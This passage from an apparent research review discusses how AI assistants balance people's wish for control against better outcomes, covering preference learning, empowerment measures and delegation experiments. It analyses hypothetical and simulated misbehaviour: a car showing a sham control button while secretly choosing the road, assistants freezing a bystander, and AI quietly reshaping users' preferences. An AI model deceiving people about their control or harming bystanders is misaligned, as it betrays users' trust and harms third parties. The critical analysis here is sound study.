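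The assistant may also be wrong about how much worse the driver's road is. Its estimate of one point depends on what it measures, and she may care about something it doesn't record. If it presents the estimate too confidently, it may talk her out of a good choice. Asking can also be a burden, especially for the diner, who has to choose whether to make choices. If he loses 0.9 from one question and gains 0.4 each time the assistant orders for him, he comes out ahead at the third meal, so this objection is serious only when the assistant keeps asking.

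### Standards for an assistant, and preferences that change

All three positions start from what the person prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change and conflict from one setting to another, so it's unclear what it would mean to match them. They think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values on one scale. For anything broader, they propose that an assistant should meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

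This fits the way people judge human assistants. A good secretary knows which decisions are her employer's, makes the trivial ones herself, and tells him when he is about to make an expensive mistake, all without estimating how much he enjoys choosing his own flights. A standard like this would protect the driver's choice even if the assistant did not know her control value.

However, a standard that suits the driver may not suit the diner. An assistant that follows "Leave people the decisions that are theirs" would hand him the menu. To do better, it would have to learn what he in particular would like. So standards seem best for setting defaults and limits, and preferences for filling in the details.

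Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise the different problem that contact with an AI system changes what people want. They treat a person's preferences and beliefs as part of what the system's actions affect. The system should still try to improve the person's wellbeing, but within five constraints. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper commitments, lead to results she would endorse afterwards, limit how much and how fast it changes her preferences, and avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

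Suppose the assistant takes over the driving, and after a year the value the driver places on control has fallen from 1.5 to 0. She is content with the better road, which gives her 10, and would endorse the arrangement if asked. By her original preferences, though, she loses about 0.4 on every trip. Asking her afterwards wouldn't reveal this loss, because the assistant has changed the preferences she judges by. The limit on influence would reveal it, because it compares her with how she would have developed under a different policy. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the change, how much to allow, and which policy to use for comparison, so their proposal for what an assistant should control is not yet specific enough to build.

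RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes research in which participants let AI agents make choices that pitted their own interest against the group's. Participants kept full control over the agents by setting their rules or goals, choosing their training data or writing their prompts, yet delegating still appeared to change participants' preferences or how they would act. A person may act differently through an agent without their preferences having changed.

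Skill can change as well. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) analyses how AI advice affects people's ability to make informed judgements and form their own values within their field. After years of letting the assistant drive, the driver may know the roads less well and choose worse routes. The assistant's advice to let it drive would then be correct partly because she had followed it.

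### How people hand decisions to machines

People are often reluctant to use algorithms, and researchers have usually blamed distrust of the machine. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) asked whether people instead dislike giving up decisions to anyone. In two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

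That is hard to explain by distrust of AI alone. It also resembles Freundt and colleagues' finding that people paid less to avoid a coin toss than to avoid a stranger's decision, and suggests that people may treat an AI agent more like the coin than the stranger. But hiring and forecasting reward skill, so some participants may have kept decisions because they still thought they could beat the agent. The experiments are good evidence that people under-delegate, but weaker evidence that they do so for the sake of control.

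People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model. Considerably more people chose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and their own forecasts were better as a result. The size of the modification allowed made little difference. People apparently wanted some say in the forecast but not necessarily much, so an assistant might be able to give good advice and still let people feel in control. For example, a car might let the driver change part of its planned route and still save most of the time the full route would have saved.

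Whether people delegate also depends on the kind of algorithm. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises experiments in which people could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. Most were happy to delegate to one that maximised average winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they would, based on their earlier choices, and they were more likely to leave it after a round that paid nothing. Dissatisfaction with its choices was not the main reason. This is awkward for preference learning, because a preference learner works like the less popular algorithm. Perhaps people see less point in delegating to an algorithm that imitates them.

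None of these results gives a fixed rate at which people trade control for benefits. In a choice experiment on delegating to AI, Schaap found that this trade-off depends heavily on context. An assistant should therefore be cautious about assuming that someone who lets it choose her music will also let it choose her doctor.

### Helping people without inferring what they want

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by building assistants that increase people's control over the world, whatever they want to do with it. They measure control by empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

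empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the person's action, S is the later state of the world, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. A driver at a junction with two open roads has one bit of empowerment, because her turn determines which of the two the car takes. With four open roads she has two bits, and if the car goes the same way whatever she does, she has none.

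Du, Tiomkin and colleagues trained an early assistant of this kind in *AvE* (2020), without giving it any information about the person's goal. They simulated the person acting at random and measured how widely the results varied. The assistant learned to increase that variation, for example by moving obstacles out of the way. This worked in simple environments but scaled poorly.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues replaced the random simulations with learned predictions in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their method works in four steps:

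1. The assistant and the person act together, and the system records what happens.
2. A neural network learns which later states tend to follow, given the situation and both their actions.
3. Another network learns the same thing without seeing the person's action.
4. The assistant earns a reward when the first network's predictions are better than the second's, because the person's action then made a difference to what happened.

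This measures effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves, not on the most influential way she could behave. Myers and colleagues prove that it gives a lower limit on the average reward people obtain if their possible goals are evenly spread, every state is reachable and the assistant looks far enough ahead. The first condition is strong, since most people's goals are concentrated on a small part of what could happen.

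In tests in Overcooked, a cooking game, the assistant played with a program that imitates human players, not with real people. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards and 5 for the older empowerment method. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69, so beating the reward-inference assistant is not a very demanding test.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code. They cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the following text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold, and to stop there. They reasoned that a programmer exerts little influence by typing predictable text, so the assistant should write that part and leave the real decisions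 to her. Simulated programmers solved difficult problems nearly three times as often with this assistant as with a more conventionally trained one.

In a blind comparison, 14 of 18 people said they would rather use this assistant than a standard one that wrote up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the standard assistant's. That is promising, but it also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. People may have liked it because it interrupted them less, and we can't tell from this study whether that or a wish to make their own decisions explains the preference.

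Predictability can also mislead an assistant about which decisions matter to someone. The driver takes her own road on 73% of ordinary trips, and on 88% when both the stakes and her control value double. The choice then matters twice as much to her, but her effective empowerment falls from 0.84 bits to 0.53 because her choice is easier to predict. An assistant that took over whenever it could predict her with more than 80% confidence, roughly the threshold in Ellis and colleagues' simulations, would take over on the important trips but not on the ordinary ones.

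### Do people seek empowerment?

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that people seek this kind of control from infancy. They review experiments in which three-month-olds learned to move a mobile with a ribbon tied to one foot. In similar experiments, infants smiled and cooed when their own actions reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did.

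Their own study gave 80 children and 120 adults a choice of three star-making machines. One always made stars of the same size, one made stars whose size depended on which slot the person used, and one made stars of random sizes. The second machine offers the most empowerment because its output is both varied and controllable. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children picked the second. For play, 59% of adults picked it, but the children divided about evenly among the three.

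The choice for work is easy to explain without any love of control, since a machine that makes whatever people ask for is more useful. Play is a better test of whether people value control for itself, but the result there is mixed. The infants' smiles are more suggestive. But none of these experiments separates felt control from actual control, because people who saw an effect follow their action were usually right to think they had caused it.

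### Control over what, and for whom?

Empowerment measures actual control, so it can miss what people value about feeling in control. If the car will take the same road whoever enters the route, entering it adds no empowerment, though the driver may still want to do it. The man at his door gains hardly any influence from a third check, and the measure gives an assistant no reason to care about his doubt. A menu with 40 dishes gives the diner up to 5.3 bits of empowerment. An assistant could preserve those bits by ordering for him and letting him change the order, but if it only maximised empowerment, it would have no reason to prefer this to making him read the menu.

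People also pursue goals that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer holiday options, and an assistant shouldn't obstruct them for that reason.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an empowerment maximiser can prefer influence over things nobody cares about. Suppose one car lets the driver choose between two roads, which gives her one bit of empowerment. Another car always chooses the road for her but lets her pick from 16 colours of cabin lighting, which gives her four bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would choose the second car for her.

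Rewarding the assistant when the person's goal is visible in what happens also fails. If someone rewired the car to take whichever of the two roads she didn't request, an observer could infer from every trip which road she wanted, but she would never get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that guarantees have to come from measuring whether people can attain their goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of a person's power. For each goal she might have, they estimate the probability that she would reach it if she tried, giving less credit for goals that take longer. With the setting they favour, her power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared results. Squaring gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably. Leaving delay aside, a passenger who can reliably reach either of two places has log₂(1 + 1),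 or one bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to a different pair of places, she can reach any of the four places with probability 0.5 and has log₂(4 × 0.25), or zero bits.

This removes the cabin lights from the calculation if nobody has goals about them. However, somebody must list the possible goals and model how people would pursue each one. The assistant doesn't have to infer what the driver wants, but it still needs a model of how she plans, which is what makes preference learning difficult. The proposal is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave practical tests to later work.

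More control for one person can mean less for someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user and a bystander who each tried to reach changing goals on a small grid with movable boxes. They trained assistants for the user alone, and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random:

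| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The problem is therefore not unique to empowerment. Assistants that inferred goals did more harm once they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. Training an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in 52% of the layouts where the problem had occurred and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

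Simply adding up people's power can also hide an unfair exchange. Suppose two people have two bits of power each, and an assistant could raise one to four bits by lowering the other to one. The sum would rise from four to five. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power. In one version, −log₂(2^(−first person's bits) + 2^(−second person's bits)), the total would fall from 1 to 0.83, so the assistant would leave things as they are.

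### The feeling without the fact

An assistant that tries to maximise felt control can easily cheat. Suppose the 1.5 the driver gets from choosing comes entirely from the feeling. The car could show her a button for her own road and then take the better one, as long as she couldn't tell the difference. She would get 10 for the road and 1.5 for the feeling, a total of 11.5, while the most she can get honestly on an ordinary trip is 10.5.

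Her past trips don't rule out this arrangement, because she was in control whenever she felt in control. The three moral positions differ on it. If felt control is all that matters, the car should deceive her. If the car needs her informed endorsement, it can't, because telling her about the button would end the deception. A defender of procedural utility should also reject this, on the grounds that she values making the decision and not just feeling that she made it. Most people would probably agree if they imagined finding out about the button after ten years.

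People can lose control even while keeping the final say, without anything as crude as a sham button. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes users who think of an AI adviser as a tool they can ignore whenever they like, while its advice systematically influences what they decide. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that choosing whether to use text an assistant has drafted does not by itself give someone control over the action the text carries out. If the driver approves a route every morning but the app has already removed the roads she would have liked, her approval gives her very little control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's result is worrying because, if small adjustments reassure people as much as large ones, a company can win their cooperation while giving up almost no control.

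*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that chatbot users' satisfaction was 0.72 standard deviations higher than their sense of control. It suggests that the users' corrections may not last or have predictable effects. If so, users are right to feel less in control, and the remedy is to make corrections last. A more reassuring interface would only give them a false sense of control.

An assistant can increase both a person's feeling of control and their actual control. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compared a powered wheelchair that assisted people continuously with one that assisted only where the task required it. Continuous help significantly reduced people's sense of agency. With selective help, they felt more in control because they had more control, and their performance did not suffer where precision mattered.

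*Control Without Control* (2026) deals with a less clear case, assistive robots that act on their own by interpreting cues in the user's behaviour. In interviews and observations, users can report less work and still feel in control. They do have some influence, because the robot responds to what they do, but asking them how they feel can't show whether they have the influence they think they have.

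Developers could check whether a person's requests affect the outcome by changing those requests, in simulation or in trials she has agreed to. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a measure that companies could calculate from ordinary records. It compares how often people get what they are trying to get with how often they would get it by chance. With the sham button, the driver would get her own road no more often when she asked for it than when she didn't, however much in control she said she felt.
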